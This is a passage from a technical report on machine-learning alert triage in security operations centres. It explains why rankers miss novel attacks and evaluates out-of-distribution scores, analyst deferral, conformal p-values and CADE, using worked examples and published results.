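A larger experiment in the same paper shows more clearly that a model can rank most attacks above benign traffic and still miss them at its alert threshold. Bouke and colleagues trained LightGBM on traffic from Monday to Thursday, then ran it on Friday's 703,000 flows in the order they arrived. With the combined feature set, it had an AUROC of 0.858 but detected only 8% of attack flows. During a flood of malicious traffic, its detection rate fell to 0.5% or less, although it still ranked most attacks above most benign flows. Choosing a different threshold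 from the training scores did not help, because Friday's attacks scored below that one too. In a related test on a sample of Friday's traffic, the model caught about 0.1% of 18,480 port-scan flows and none of 329 Bot flows.

These models classified raw traffic, not alerts. A triage ranker has different inputs, such as the rule that fired and its history, so the experiments are evidence that this failure can occur, but they don't measure how often it occurs in triage.

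### Why some new attacks still rank high

New attacks often share features with old ones. For example, an alert from a port scan with a new tool may reach the same leaf as past attacks. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) criticises detection research for assuming that zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws unknown to defenders, create new patterns of activity. An intruder who enters through an unknown flaw may then scan the network and steal passwords in familiar ways, and alerts from those steps may score high.

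Experiments on network traffic partly support this objection. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, held out six attack families in turn and found average detection rates from 23% to 76%, depending on the model. Zaro also cites Sarhan and colleagues, whose detectors caught most unseen classes of attack but failed on some whose features differed markedly from those of the training attacks. Detectors can therefore catch some new attacks that resemble known ones, but they are least reliable against the most unusual attacks.

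Rarity features can also raise the score of a new alert. The hand-written formulas that Uetz and colleagues tested raise the score whenever a type of alert is rare. A learned ranker does so only if rare alerts in its training data tended to be attacks. If most of them came from software rollouts, the ranker may learn to lower the score of rare alerts. A fixed formula avoids that error, but it also moves the rare alerts from every rollout up the queue.

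Finally, a team can override the ranker with a hand-written rule, such as one that forbids the system from closing critical-severity alerts. Sophos alerts have a fixed severity, but AACT does not use it as a feature, and Turcotte and colleagues describe no rule that lets it override the score. Such an override would help only when a new attack triggers a detection rule that its author rated critical. The malware in the earlier example triggered a general rule about logging, which its author might well have rated medium, in which case the system could still close the alert.

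## Scores that flag unfamiliar alerts

An out-of-distribution score estimates how unlike the training data an input is. A triage system can calculate this score for each alert and send the alert to an analyst if the score exceeds a cut-off, however low the ranker placed the alert. Some scores, such as maximum softmax probability, energy and ensemble disagreement, use the ranker's output. Others, such as Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance, reconstruction error and the isolation forest score, compare the alert with past alerts.

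None of these scores has a natural cut-off. A common method is to calculate the score for benign alerts kept out of training and set the cut-off at the 99th percentile. About 1% of benign alerts will then exceed it if benign alerts stay the same, but they often change. Zaro set the cut-offs of three attack detectors on the earlier part of each day's network traffic and tested them on the later part, where the false positive rate was 1.4% to 1.6% instead of the target 1%.

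### An alert that fits neither class

Suppose that each alert has only two features, x₁ and x₂. Benign alerts form a round cloud centred on (0, 0), and attacks form another centred on (4, 0). Both clouds are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction (identity covariance), and the two kinds of alert are equally common (equal priors). The best possible classifier for these data computes the log-odds of attack, which are half the difference between two squared distances:

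log-odds = ½ · (squared distance from benign centre − squared distance from attack centre) = 4x₁ − 8

The result is zero at x₁ = 2, halfway between the clouds. The second feature cancels out because it does not help separate attacks from benign alerts.

A new attack produces an alert at (−3, 6). Its log-odds are 4 × (−3) − 8 = −20, so the classifier puts the probability of an attack at about 2 in a billion. But the alert is far from typical benign alerts. Its squared distance from the benign centre is 3² + 6² = 45, while 99% of benign alerts have a squared distance below 9.2 and only about one in 6 billion would lie as far out. The classifier chooses "benign" because it has only two labels and the alert is even farther from the attack centre, at a squared distance of 85.

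### Scores from the ranker's own output

A classifier usually computes a raw number for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Softmax converts the logit fₖ for each class k into a probability pₖ, and the maximum softmax probability is the largest pₖ. The system flags an input when this value is low, on the theory that a model will be less certain about unfamiliar inputs. The method is simple, and Li and colleagues note that it remains competitive with more elaborate ones.

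Its weakness is that softmax compares the known classes only with one another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that these relative probabilities need not measure whether the input belongs to any of the classes. In the two-cloud example, the maximum softmax probability is 0.99966 at the benign centre and 0.999999998 at (−3, 6), so the strange alert gets a higher familiarity score than the most typical benign one.

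In triage, there is a further problem. Let s be the ranker's score, meaning the total probability of all the attack classes, or 1 − P(benign). For any alert whose most likely class is benign, the maximum softmax probability is P(benign), so:

1 − max pₖ = 1 − P(benign) = s

The measure of unfamiliarity is therefore the ranker's own score. An alert that the ranker scored 0.02 also gets 0.02 for unfamiliarity. Sorting by unfamiliarity does not change the order of the alerts the ranker called benign, and flagging those above 0.02 is the same as lowering the ranker's threshold to 0.02. The system can flag a new attack that scores near zero only by also sending analysts every alert that ranks above it.

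The energy score uses the size of the logits as well as the differences between them:

energy = −T · ln Σₖ exp(fₖ / T)

T is a constant called the temperature, often set to 1. If every logit is low, the energy is high, which suggests that no class fits the input. The difficulty is that anyone can add the same number to all the logits without changing the probabilities or the training loss. The three classifiers below give identical probabilities for every alert in the two-cloud example, but their energies differ:

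| Benign logit | Attack logit | Energy at (0, 0) | Energy at (−3, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −½ · squared distance from benign centre | −½ · squared distance from attack centre | 0 | 22.5 |
| 0 | 4x₁ − 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 − 2x₁ | 2x₁ − 4 | −4 | −10 |

Energy clearly separates the strange alert from a typical one with the first pair of logits. With the second pair it doesn't separate them, and with the third it makes the strange alert look more familiar than the typical one. Ordinary training doesn't favour the first pair. Many two-label rankers also produce only one logit, which is equivalent to fixing the other at 0. Their energy equals ln(1 − s), so it provides no information beyond the score. *From Approximation to Emergence* acknowledges that energy separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better in some settings, but says it still needs calibration on representative data.

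An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same task from different random starts or different samples of the data. Averaging their probabilities and measuring the uncertainty of the average would mix two things: alerts that every model finds doubtful and alerts on which the models conflict. A subtraction isolates the conflict:

disagreement = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

H(p) is the entropy, −p · ln(p) − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. If one ranker scores an alert 0.1 and another scores it 0.9, their disagreement is 0.37. If both score it 0.5, their disagreement is 0. Disagreement can therefore be low for a familiar type of alert that analysts escalate half the time, while maximum softmax would flag it.

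But models trained on similar data often make the same mistake. In the two-cloud example, every well-trained model learns something close to 4x₁ − 8, so they all score (−3, 6) near zero. An ensemble of rankers like Sophos's AACT would score a new category no better than a single ranker, because every model would receive the same default value of 0 for the category's history.

Li and colleagues add that disagreement between models shrinks as the training data grow. With unlimited data, the models would all agree, even on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers tested this by estimating the uncertainty in the last layer of an image classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the classifier got worse at detecting unfamiliar ones, until it did little better than a single model.

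Zaro's experiments did not include an ensemble, but they suggest when one might help. In five training runs of one neural network, one run detected 88.2% of botnet traffic absent from training and the other four detected none, so their scores must have conflicted. On password guessing, five runs of another network all detected 0.0%. Their scores may still have varied below the threshold, but there is less reason to expect useful disagreement.

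### Distance from past alerts

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an alert lies from the centre of the nearest class, in units that allow for the spread of the data:

D²(x) = min over c of (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

Here x is the alert's features, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. In the two-cloud example, Σ is the identity matrix, so D² is the ordinary squared distance. The strange alert has a D² of 45, which is above the cut-off of 9.2, so it goes to an analyst.

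D² depends on how much benign alerts vary in each feature. If the second feature had a standard deviation of 6 instead of 1, the same alert would have a D² of 9 + 36/36 = 10, barely above the cut-off. An attack can have an extreme value for a feature such as transfer size and still look ordinary, because benign transfers also vary widely in size.

The formula also gives each class a single centre, whereas benign alerts usually form many groups. If half of them cluster at (−5, 0) and half at (5, 0), their average is (0, 0), where there are no alerts. An attack at that point would have a distance of zero.

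Nearest-neighbour distance avoids that problem by measuring how far an alert is from individual past alerts:

dₖ(x) = distance from x to its k-th closest training alert

An alert in the empty space between two groups is far from every neighbour, so its score is high. The method also works on the strange alert at (−3, 6), which is 6.7 from the benign centre. Among 10,000 benign training alerts, the most remote would typically be about 4.3 from the centre, so the strange alert's nearest benign neighbour would be at least about 2 away. A typical alert near the centre has a neighbour within about 0.01.

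This method is vulnerable to missed attacks in the reference data. With k = 10, ten near-identical alerts from one missed attack are enough to make the next such alert look familiar. If analysts had closed the 1,100 alerts from the supercomputing center's database server as benign, those alerts could have become each other's neighbours in the next round of training.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) shows how much this kind of contamination can matter. A test on scanned documents treated memos as the unfamiliar class, although the detectors' reference data already contained them. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.555 and nearest-neighbour distance 0.634. When Balachandran removed the memos from training and refitted everything, using the same formulas, the figures rose to 0.937 and 0.924.

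### Reconstruction and isolation

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Its score is the squared difference between the input x and the rebuilt version x̂:

error(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

If the network has trained only on benign alerts, it learns the patterns in them, such as that backups are large and run at night. It should then be worse at reconstructing an alert that breaks those patterns.

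The simplest autoencoder that compresses each alert to one number, trained on both clouds, keeps x₁ and replaces x₂ with its average of 0. It rebuilds (−3, 6) as (−3, 0), a squared error of 36, compared with an average of 1 for ordinary alerts. However, it rebuilds (−30, 0) with zero error, even though that alert is 30 standard deviations from the benign centre, because the alert is unusual only in x₁.

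A more elaborate version has done well on network traffic. *NetVAD* (Fürst, Levi and Steindl, 2026) adds an autoencoder, trained only on benign flows, to a model pre-trained on large amounts of traffic. On ToN-IoT, a public dataset of attacks on networks of connected devices, it detected 96.2% of attack flows at a false-positive rate of 5.0%. However, the researchers used 2,000 labelled attack flows to choose the threshold, so the method as tested still relied on examples of attacks. Recall also varied between attack types, and was 80% for denial-of-service floods.

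NetVAD's precision in that test was 99.9%. Together with the reported recall and false-positive rate, this implies that the test data contained dozens of attack flows for every benign one, roughly the reverse of the proportions in a SOC.

An isolation forest takes a different approach. It draws a small random sample of the training data and splits it repeatedly, each time choosing a random feature and a random value within that feature's range. An unusual alert tends to end up alone after a few splits, while a typical one needs many. Over a large number of such trees, the score is:

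score(x) = 2^(−h(x) / c(n))

Here h(x) is the average number of splits needed to isolate the alert, n is the sample size, and c(n) is the average expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 when n is 256. An alert isolated after 3 splits scores 0.82, and one that takes 10.2 scores 0.5.

Choosing features at random works poorly when an alert is unusual in only one of them. With 82 features and eight splits on the way down a tree, only about 9% of trees would use that feature along the alert's path, and the rest would score the alert as ordinary. The method can also miss strange combinations of normal values, since each split uses a single feature.

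Published results for isolation forests vary widely. On the ToN-IoT dataset, Fürst and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.953, whereas an earlier study by Gorbett and colleagues obtained 0.567, close to chance. The two studies used different features, and the earlier one included packet contents.

### A test with six held-out attack families

Zaro directly compared attack classifiers with detectors of unusual traffic on six held-out attack families. The experiment used a corrected version of the CICIDS-2017 dataset, five random seeds for each family, and a threshold for each method set to give 1% false positives. The four attack classifiers were two tree-based models (a random forest and XGBoost), a convolutional neural network and a transformer. The detectors, an isolation forest and an autoencoder, were trained only on benign traffic, so they had not seen any of the attacks.

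| Held-out family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
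| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Web attack | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% | 10.5% | 4.6% |

All four classifiers detected at least 99.9% of attacks from families they had trained on. The botnet and web-attack rows are unreliable because they come from only 221 and 32 test flows per seed, respectively, and vary widely between seeds.

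The two detectors built to find unusual traffic did worst, although their average AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.90. On distributed denial of service, a flood sent from many machines, the autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.959 but detected only 0.6% of attack flows. That AUROC means attack flows ranked below 4.1% of benign flows on average, and the team can handle false alarms on only 1% of benign flows. Zaro attributes the result to a long tail of unusual flows in benign traffic, which fill the top of the ranking.

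For the same reason, a high AUROC on unfamiliar traffic is weak evidence that a detector would help analysts. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) report AUROCs above 0.94 on four out-of-distribution traffic tasks in *NetMamba+*. The autoencoder in Zaro's test also had an AUROC above 0.94 on distributed denial-of-service traffic but missed nearly all of it.

Zaro also tested maximum softmax probability. The two tree-based models learned a separate class for each known attack family, and the system flagged a flow if the most probable class was an attack, or if it was "benign" with low confidence. For every seed, model and family, the detection rate was identical to that of the simpler score 1 − P(benign), which confirmed the derivation above.

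With these multi-class models, average detection fell from 76.2% to 67.0% for the random forest and rose from 40.2% to 52.7% for XGBoost. The softmax rule cannot have caused the rise for XGBoost, since 1 − P(benign) did equally well. Most of the rise, 11.6 of the 12.5 points, came from the small and erratic botnet family.

Port scans are the exception in the table, because the isolation forest caught 61.0% of them, more than any classifier and six times as many as XGBoost. A SOC that ran both would have detected more port scans than with XGBoost alone, but would also have had up to twice as many false alarms. For the other five families, the isolation forest would have added almost nothing.

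This preprint by one researcher covers network flows, not alerts, and did not test energy, ensembles, Mahalanobis distance or nearest-neighbour distance. Even if one of those methods worked well on one ranker, it might not work well on another. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared detection methods across 56 models and found that the particular pairing of model and method accounted for over 20% of the variation in performance. A team therefore has to test a score on its own ranker, with its own held-out attacks.

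### The cost of benign novelty

Suppose that 5 of a SOC's 10,000 daily alerts come from unfamiliar attacks, and that a detector catches 95% of them with a false-positive rate of 5%. That is about as good as NetVAD's result on ToN-IoT. On an average day the detector flags:

- 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 attack alerts
- 0.05 × 9,995 = 500 other alerts

Of about 505 flags, 4.75 are correct, or 0.9%. At 12 alerts an hour, the rate Erbacher assumed, reading one day's flags would take 42 hours of work. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05%.

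Even so, analysts would find 19 times as many unfamiliar attacks by reading the flagged alerts as by reading the same number at random. If they read 505 random alerts a day, they would find an unfamiliar attack about once every four days. The improvement may be worthwhile for a team that can spare the time.

A fixed false-positive rate also doesn't account for days with unusually many false positives. If the detector also flags 95% of the 3,000 alerts from the software rollout in the earlier example, the day's total rises to about 3,350 flags, of which 0.14% are correct.

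A system can try to limit the flood by giving less weight to signals that fire often. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this in a simulated company modelled on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. One signal fired whenever a program ran on the network for the first time. The system combined it with others into a risk score for each machine or user, after discounting it for frequency. In the formula that Canale recommends, a signal of strength s that fires f times a day has this weight:

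weight = s / (1 + f / 10)

The weighting reduces a signal that fires 300 times a day to 1/31 of its strength. This protects analysts from false alarms, but it also suppressed the signal that revealed attacks using new malicious programs. When the simulated company began to install 300 new harmless programs a day, recall on those attacks fell from 0.70 to 0.05.

A classifier that examined the contents of each program restored recall to 0.95, with 1.6 to 5.3 false alarms a day. But it too failed on some unfamiliar harmless programs, producing 57 to 539 false alarms a day when they came from software-building tools absent from its training data.

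The same problem appears in real data. Canale also ran the detectors on 58 days of authentication logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL), during which a red team hired to act like attackers broke into machines. The novelty signals, such as a user logging in to a machine for the first time, fired 32,000 times a day. The red team's logins looked new, but so did millions of legitimate ones. If each analyst read 12 signals an hour, it would take 333 analysts working eight-hour shifts to read a day's signals. LANL was a hard case because the detectors had only one kind of log and no tables linking users to their machines.

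### Whether the scores measure the right thing

Li and colleagues object that most of these scores do not measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Uncertainty scores measure whether a model is unsure which known label to assign, and distance scores measure whether its internal features are far from those it produced in training. These properties can coincide with being out-of-distribution, but not always, and the researchers argue that adjusting the formulas will not fix this mismatch.

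Distance scores can miss an unfamiliar alert if they are computed from a classifier's internal features. In the two-cloud example, an alert at (0, 6) is clearly unusual in the original features, where its squared distance from the benign centre is 36. But a classifier needs only x₁ to separate the clouds, so its internal features may discard x₂. If it does, the alert is reduced to x₁ = 0, the same value as the most typical benign alert, and no distance formula applied to those features can distinguish the two.

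To measure how much information image classifiers lose in this way, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the networks' internal features, using labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Real detectors don't have such examples in advance, so this classifier's error rate approximates the lowest that any distance score could achieve. It still confused familiar and unfamiliar images on difficult image sets, and this minimum error was above 5% even with the largest network they tested.

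Where the information survived, detectors often had no way to identify which features to use. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in feature space, chosen by looking at the unfamiliar images, raised its AUROC by over 10 points on average. Directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. A SOC would have the same problem, because nobody knows in advance which features will distinguish the next new attack.

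Uncertainty scores also did poorly. Across 14 image models, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Images of several objects had high uncertainty even though they came from the training distribution. The scores did even worse for a language model that classified sentence pairs with 96.3% accuracy. With the threshold set the same way, over 92% of unfamiliar pairs were accepted.

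#### Attempts at a remedy

Li and colleagues tested several training methods that might solve the problem. One of them, outlier exposure, also trains the model on examples of unfamiliar inputs, teaching it to make less confident predictions about them. This improved detection on most of their tests involving new classes, but it cut the model's accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images. In triage, that could mean less accurate scores for known activity in a new form, such as an updated program.

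Another remedy is to add an "anything else" class. The researchers trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The extra class worked on bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A ranker with an extra class built from old attacks might similarly catch only new attacks that resemble the old ones.

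A more promising reply is to run an autoencoder or isolation forest on the alert's original features instead of the classifier's, since (0, 6) still looks strange there. Li and colleagues answer that modelling familiar data well is also a different task from recognising what is unfamiliar. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is out-of-distribution depends on how likely x is under both the new distribution and the old one, and a model of the old data contains no information about the new distribution.

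In their example with a single feature, familiar values follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow another centred on 2. A detector fits a normal curve to the familiar data and flags values that the curve makes unlikely. The most accurate curve is centred on 0, so the detector scores −2 and 2 the same, even though 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Moving the curve's centre left makes it fit the familiar data less well but improves detection, because the detector then flags high values and not low ones.

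This argument shows that no score can be best for every kind of novelty. Scores can still be useful, as the isolation forest was in finding the port scans. How much a score helps depends on whether new attacks happen to differ from benign alerts in the features it weights most heavily.

Balachandran's work on contaminated tests partly answers this objection by showing that some apparent detection failures are errors in the benchmark. But contamination doesn't account for the results of Li and colleagues. Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets for it, and the check flagged only one, a pair that is hard to separate anyway. Balachandran calls the two findings complementary. In 19 corrected tests, a classifier trained with examples of the unfamiliar class identified it with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and detectors without such examples never matched that performance,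 which supports the original objection.

#### Novelty outside the model's focus

There is also evidence that a model's task affects which unfamiliar inputs a score can detect. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detection methods on seven sets of medical and industrial images. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often missed someone in a gorilla suit. The researchers added small foreign objects, such as ink marks, to images or selected images that already contained them. They then compared how well the methods detected objects that resembled what the model was trained to examine and objects that did not.

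Most methods were worse at detecting unfamiliar objects that did not resemble the training data. In a classifier for skin lesions, which are reddish, Mahalanobis distance detected red ink with a 31.5% higher AUROC than black ink. This contradicts the usual assumption that inputs are easier to detect the more they differ from the training data. The researchers digitally recoloured some of the objects to check that colour was responsible, rather than some other difference between the images.

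Performance dropped more for methods that use internal features than for those that use the model's confidence. Anthony and colleagues suggest that changes in colour fall along directions in which the features already vary a lot. Mahalanobis distance divides by that variation, so it gives such changes little weight, as in the example where a standard deviation of 6 reduced D² from 45 to 10.

The study covers only images. A comparable failure could occur in triage if a ranker has learned to rely mainly on failed logins and an attack's only odd feature is the size of a data transfer. If transfer sizes already vary widely among benign alerts, even a very large theft could receive a normal distance score.

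## Sending unfamiliar alerts to an analyst

An out-of-distribution score only helps if the system acts on it. The usual action is deferral, in which the system declines to decide and sends the alert to a person. A triage system with deferral has three possible outcomes:

1. If the ranker's score is above its threshold, escalate the alert.
2. If not, but the out-of-distribution score is above its cut-off, defer the alert.
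3. Otherwise, close it.

The same analyst may receive both escalated alerts, which resemble past attacks, and deferred alerts, which don't closely resemble anything in the training data. The analyst needs to know which kind each alert is, because the ranker's low score on a deferred alert is poor evidence that the alert is harmless.

A system can also defer to a slower, more thorough program. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 malware detector by Augello and colleagues that runs a light analysis on the user's device and sends likely mistakes to a remote server for a second analysis.

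### Setting the cut-off from the analyst budget

Every deferral uses some of the analyst budget. In the earlier example, a SOC received 10,000 alerts a day and the ranker escalated 109. If the analysts can read 200 alerts a day, they have time for 91 deferrals:

share to defer = (budget − escalated) / (alerts not escalated) = (200 − 109) / 9,891 = 0.92%

The team therefore sets the cut-off at the out-of-distribution score that 0.92% of recent non-escalated alerts exceeded.

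On the day of a large software rollout, a fixed cut-off could send analysts thousands of alerts, as in the earlier example. The team could instead send them only the 91 most unfamiliar alerts each day, but then alerts from a new attack would have to rank above those from the rollout to be included. Grouping near-identical alerts and reading a few from each group reduces this problem.

The team also needs a rule for deferred alerts that nobody has read by the end of the day. If they expire as "benign", the system has only delayed closing them.

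Researchers have also tried to train systems to decide when to defer to an analyst. The survey by Ndichu and colleagues includes a 2025 preprint on learning to defer from human feedback. But a learned rule depends on past alerts, as the ranker does, so it may also fail on a new kind of alert.

### Conformal p-values

Out-of-distribution scores come in different units, which makes cut-offs hard to interpret. Conformal evaluation puts them on a common scale by comparing each new alert with past alerts of the same class. Jordaney and colleagues introduced the method to malware detection in 2017 with a system named Transcend. In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) developed faster versions of the method in a system named Transcendent. Both systems "reject", or defer, uncertain predictions.

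Applied to alerts, the simplest version works as follows:

1. Engineers train the ranker on some of the labelled alerts and keep the rest as a calibration set.
2. They choose a nonconformity measure, a number that is higher the less an alert resembles past members of a class. Distance from the centre of the class is one example.
3. When a new alert arrives, the ranker predicts its class. The system counts how many calibration alerts in that class are at least as strange as the new one.
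4. The system converts the count to a p-value and defers the alert if the p-value is below the threshold for that class.

The formula is:

p = (number at least as strange + 1) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of calibration alerts in the predicted class. Suppose the ranker labels an alert benign, and 3 of the 999 benign calibration alerts are at least as strange as that alert. Then p = 4 / 1,000 = 0.004, which is below a threshold of 0.01, so the system defers the alert. If 200 calibration alerts were at least as strange, p would be 0.201 and the system would close the alert.

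The added 1 counts the new alert itself. *FIRCE* (Barrett, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for network intrusions. Barbero and colleagues leave out both 1s, which gives 3 / 999, or 0.003. The difference is small here, but the formal guarantee described below holds only with the added 1.

The size of the calibration set limits how low the p-value can go. With 99 calibration alerts, even the strangest alert has a p-value of 0.01, so a system that defers alerts only when the p-value is below 0.01 would never defer any.

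Each class has its own threshold because the p-values of the ranker's mistakes may differ between classes. Barbero and colleagues try random combinations of thresholds on the calibration data. Among those that reject less than 15% of predictions, they keep the combination with the highest F1 score on the accepted ones. The benign threshold matters most in triage because alerts that the ranker labels as attacks go to an analyst anyway.

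#### The choice of nonconformity measure

Conformal evaluation changes the scale of a measure but not the order in which it ranks alerts within a class. It therefore cannot repair a poor measure. In the earlier two-cloud example, the new attack at (−3, 6) was far from all benign alerts, yet the classifier was almost certain that it was benign. With 999 benign calibration alerts, two measures give opposite results:

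| Nonconformity measure | p-value at (−3, 6) | Outcome at a threshold of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − P(benign) | about 0.999 | Close |
| Squared distance from the benign centre | 0.001 | Defer |

Barrett and colleagues use 1 minus the probability of the predicted class, which for benign predictions is again just the ranker's own score.

### What drift does to the guarantee

The formal guarantee assumes that a new benign alert and the benign calibration alerts are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. When the system ranks them all by strangeness, the new alert is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so its chance of being among the strangest ten is at most 1%. A system that defers benign predictions with a p-value of 0.01 or less would therefore defer, on average, at most 1% of benign alerts, or about 100 a day in the example.

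Drift breaks the exchangeability assumption because later alerts come from a different distribution. After a software rollout, new benign alerts may repeatedly rank among the strangest, so the system may defer 30% of benign alerts instead of 1%. Barbero and colleagues also tested CP-Reject, an earlier method that relies directly on conformal prediction, on Android apps collected over several years. Its F1 score was similar for the predictions it kept and those it rejected, which they attribute to the loss of exchangeability.

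Even without drift, the guarantee limits only how many benign alerts the system defers. It sets no minimum share of new attacks that the system must catch. An attack that looks like a typical benign alert will have a high p-value.

A p-value is also not the probability that an alert is familiar, so a low p-value does not imply a high probability that the data have drifted, although Barbero and colleagues interpret it that way. In a stream of 10,000 benign alerts that has not changed, about 40 will have a p-value of 0.004 or less by chance.

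P-values remain useful under drift for ranking alerts and as a warning. If a threshold that should defer 1% of alerts starts to defer 5%, the stream has probably changed, and the team can see this before it has new labels. Barbero and colleagues recommend treating a rising rejection rate as a reason to retrain the model. The rate alone doesn't show whether an attack or a harmless rollout caused the rise.

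### How well conformal deferral has worked

Barbero and colleagues tested Transcendent on 259,235 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained and calibrated on the 2014 apps and tested on each later month. They report that without rejection, the classifier became worse than random in under a year.

The original Transcend retrains the classifier once for every training example, which they estimated would take 1.9 years of processor time. They compared three faster versions, whose average F1 scores over 48 months were:

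| Version | All apps, no rejection | Accepted apps | Rejected apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten splits, p-values pooled | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| One split | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Ten splits, majority vote | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.06 |

The large improvement on accepted apps is encouraging. The F1 scores of zero on rejected apps show that the classifier would have missed all the rejected malware. They don't show that it would have misclassified every rejected app, as Barbero and colleagues conclude, because F1 ignores benign apps that the classifier correctly labels benign. The rejected apps could also include many harmless ones that it had labelled correctly.

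The workload would also be much larger in a SOC. Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day, fewer than the 80 samples a day that Miller and colleagues estimate an average company can label. Rejecting 15% of 10,000 daily alerts would send analysts 1,500 more a day, which would take 125 hours to read at 12 an hour. Barbero and colleagues found that a different setting kept rejections below 10%, but the system then accepted more wrong predictions.

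They also report that p-values worked better than raw probabilities, possibly because the thresholds were better rather than because p-values carried more information. In their test on Windows malware, the nonconformity measure was the classifier's own output probability, so the p-values ranked files within each predicted class in the same order as the probabilities.

Their experiment is still more realistic than the original evaluation of Transcend. That evaluation simulated drift by joining two collections of apps, which differed far more than apps from successive years normally do. This probably made the drifting apps easier to detect.

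#### A 2026 successor for network traffic

Barrett and colleagues applied conformal evaluation to traffic from ten smart-home and other connected devices. The training data included four kinds of flood attack, and the later data added a fifth. All the versions they tested had near-perfect scores.

The new attack was probably too similar to the old ones to test deferral. It was a flood of web requests, and the training data already contained another attack of that kind. One version had an F1 score of 0.9999 without ever detecting enough drift to retrain. Barrett and colleagues leave the detection of unseen attack families to future work.

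Barrett and colleagues' own version has a further problem because, as they describe it, it trains one model on all the data and then calibrates it on the same data. Models usually fit their training examples better than new ones, so even without drift, the calibration examples and new traffic are not exchangeable, and the new traffic may look strange.

### Learning a distance with CADE

Conformal evaluation needs a good measure of strangeness, and a distance calculated from hundreds of raw features may be a poor one. Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *CADE* (2021), learn a distance from labelled examples. CADE is a contrastive autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a few numbers while keeping members of a class close together and different classes apart. Its training loss has two parts:

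loss = reconstruction error + λ · (contrastive loss)

The contrastive loss applies to pairs of examples, where d is the distance between the two examples in the compressed space. A pair from the same class adds d² to the loss. A pair from different classes adds (m − d)² if d is less than a chosen margin m, and nothing otherwise. The constant λ sets the weight of the contrastive loss in the total loss.

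With a margin of 10, two benign alerts at a distance of 4 add 16 to the loss, so training pulls them together. A benign alert and an attack at the same distance add 36, so training pushes them apart until they are at least 10 apart and add nothing to the loss.

To test a new alert, CADE measures its distance d from the centre of each class and calculates:

score = |d − median distance| / MAD

CADE computes the median over the training examples in that class. MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how much their distances typically vary. CADE then takes the lowest score over all classes and flags the alert if that score exceeds 3.5.

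Suppose benign alerts have a median distance of 2 from their class centre and a MAD of 0.5, while attacks have a median of 3 and a MAD of 1. A new alert lies 5 from the benign centre and 10 from the attack centre. It scores 6 for the benign class and 7 for the attack class, so CADE flags it. Oddly, CADE also flags an alert exactly at the benign centre if it is far from the attack class, because its benign score is |0 − 2| / 0.5 = 4.

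#### Explaining what changed

CADE also identifies a few features that account for most of the distance between a flagged example and its nearest class. A simplified version could replace features of a strange alert with typical benign values. If changing the parent program and destination address reduced the distance from 5 to 2.5, the system would show the analyst those two features.

Many other explanation methods look for features that move an example across the boundary between two classes. Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that this works poorly for drift because there are too few drifting examples to locate the boundary. Their own method gives the analyst a place to start by describing how the alert is unusual, but it doesn't establish whether the alert is malicious.

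#### Results and later work

CADE had an average F1 score of at least 0.96 at detecting unfamiliar examples in two public datasets, one of Android malware and one of network intrusions. Yang, Guo and colleagues also worked with a security company to test it on Windows malware collected in 2019 and 2020. When trained on 10 families and tested on 160 unseen ones, CADE had an F1 score of 0.95. All the files were malicious, so the test does not show how often CADE would flag new but harmless software.

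CADE was designed for data with several labelled classes, which may limit it in triage. If "benign" is a single class, training pulls backups, failed logins and software updates together, although they have little in common. The network may do this by discarding features that would have revealed a new attack. The reconstruction error discourages this because the network needs those features to rebuild its input, so the outcome depends heavily on λ, the weight given to pulling classes together and apart relative to reconstruction.

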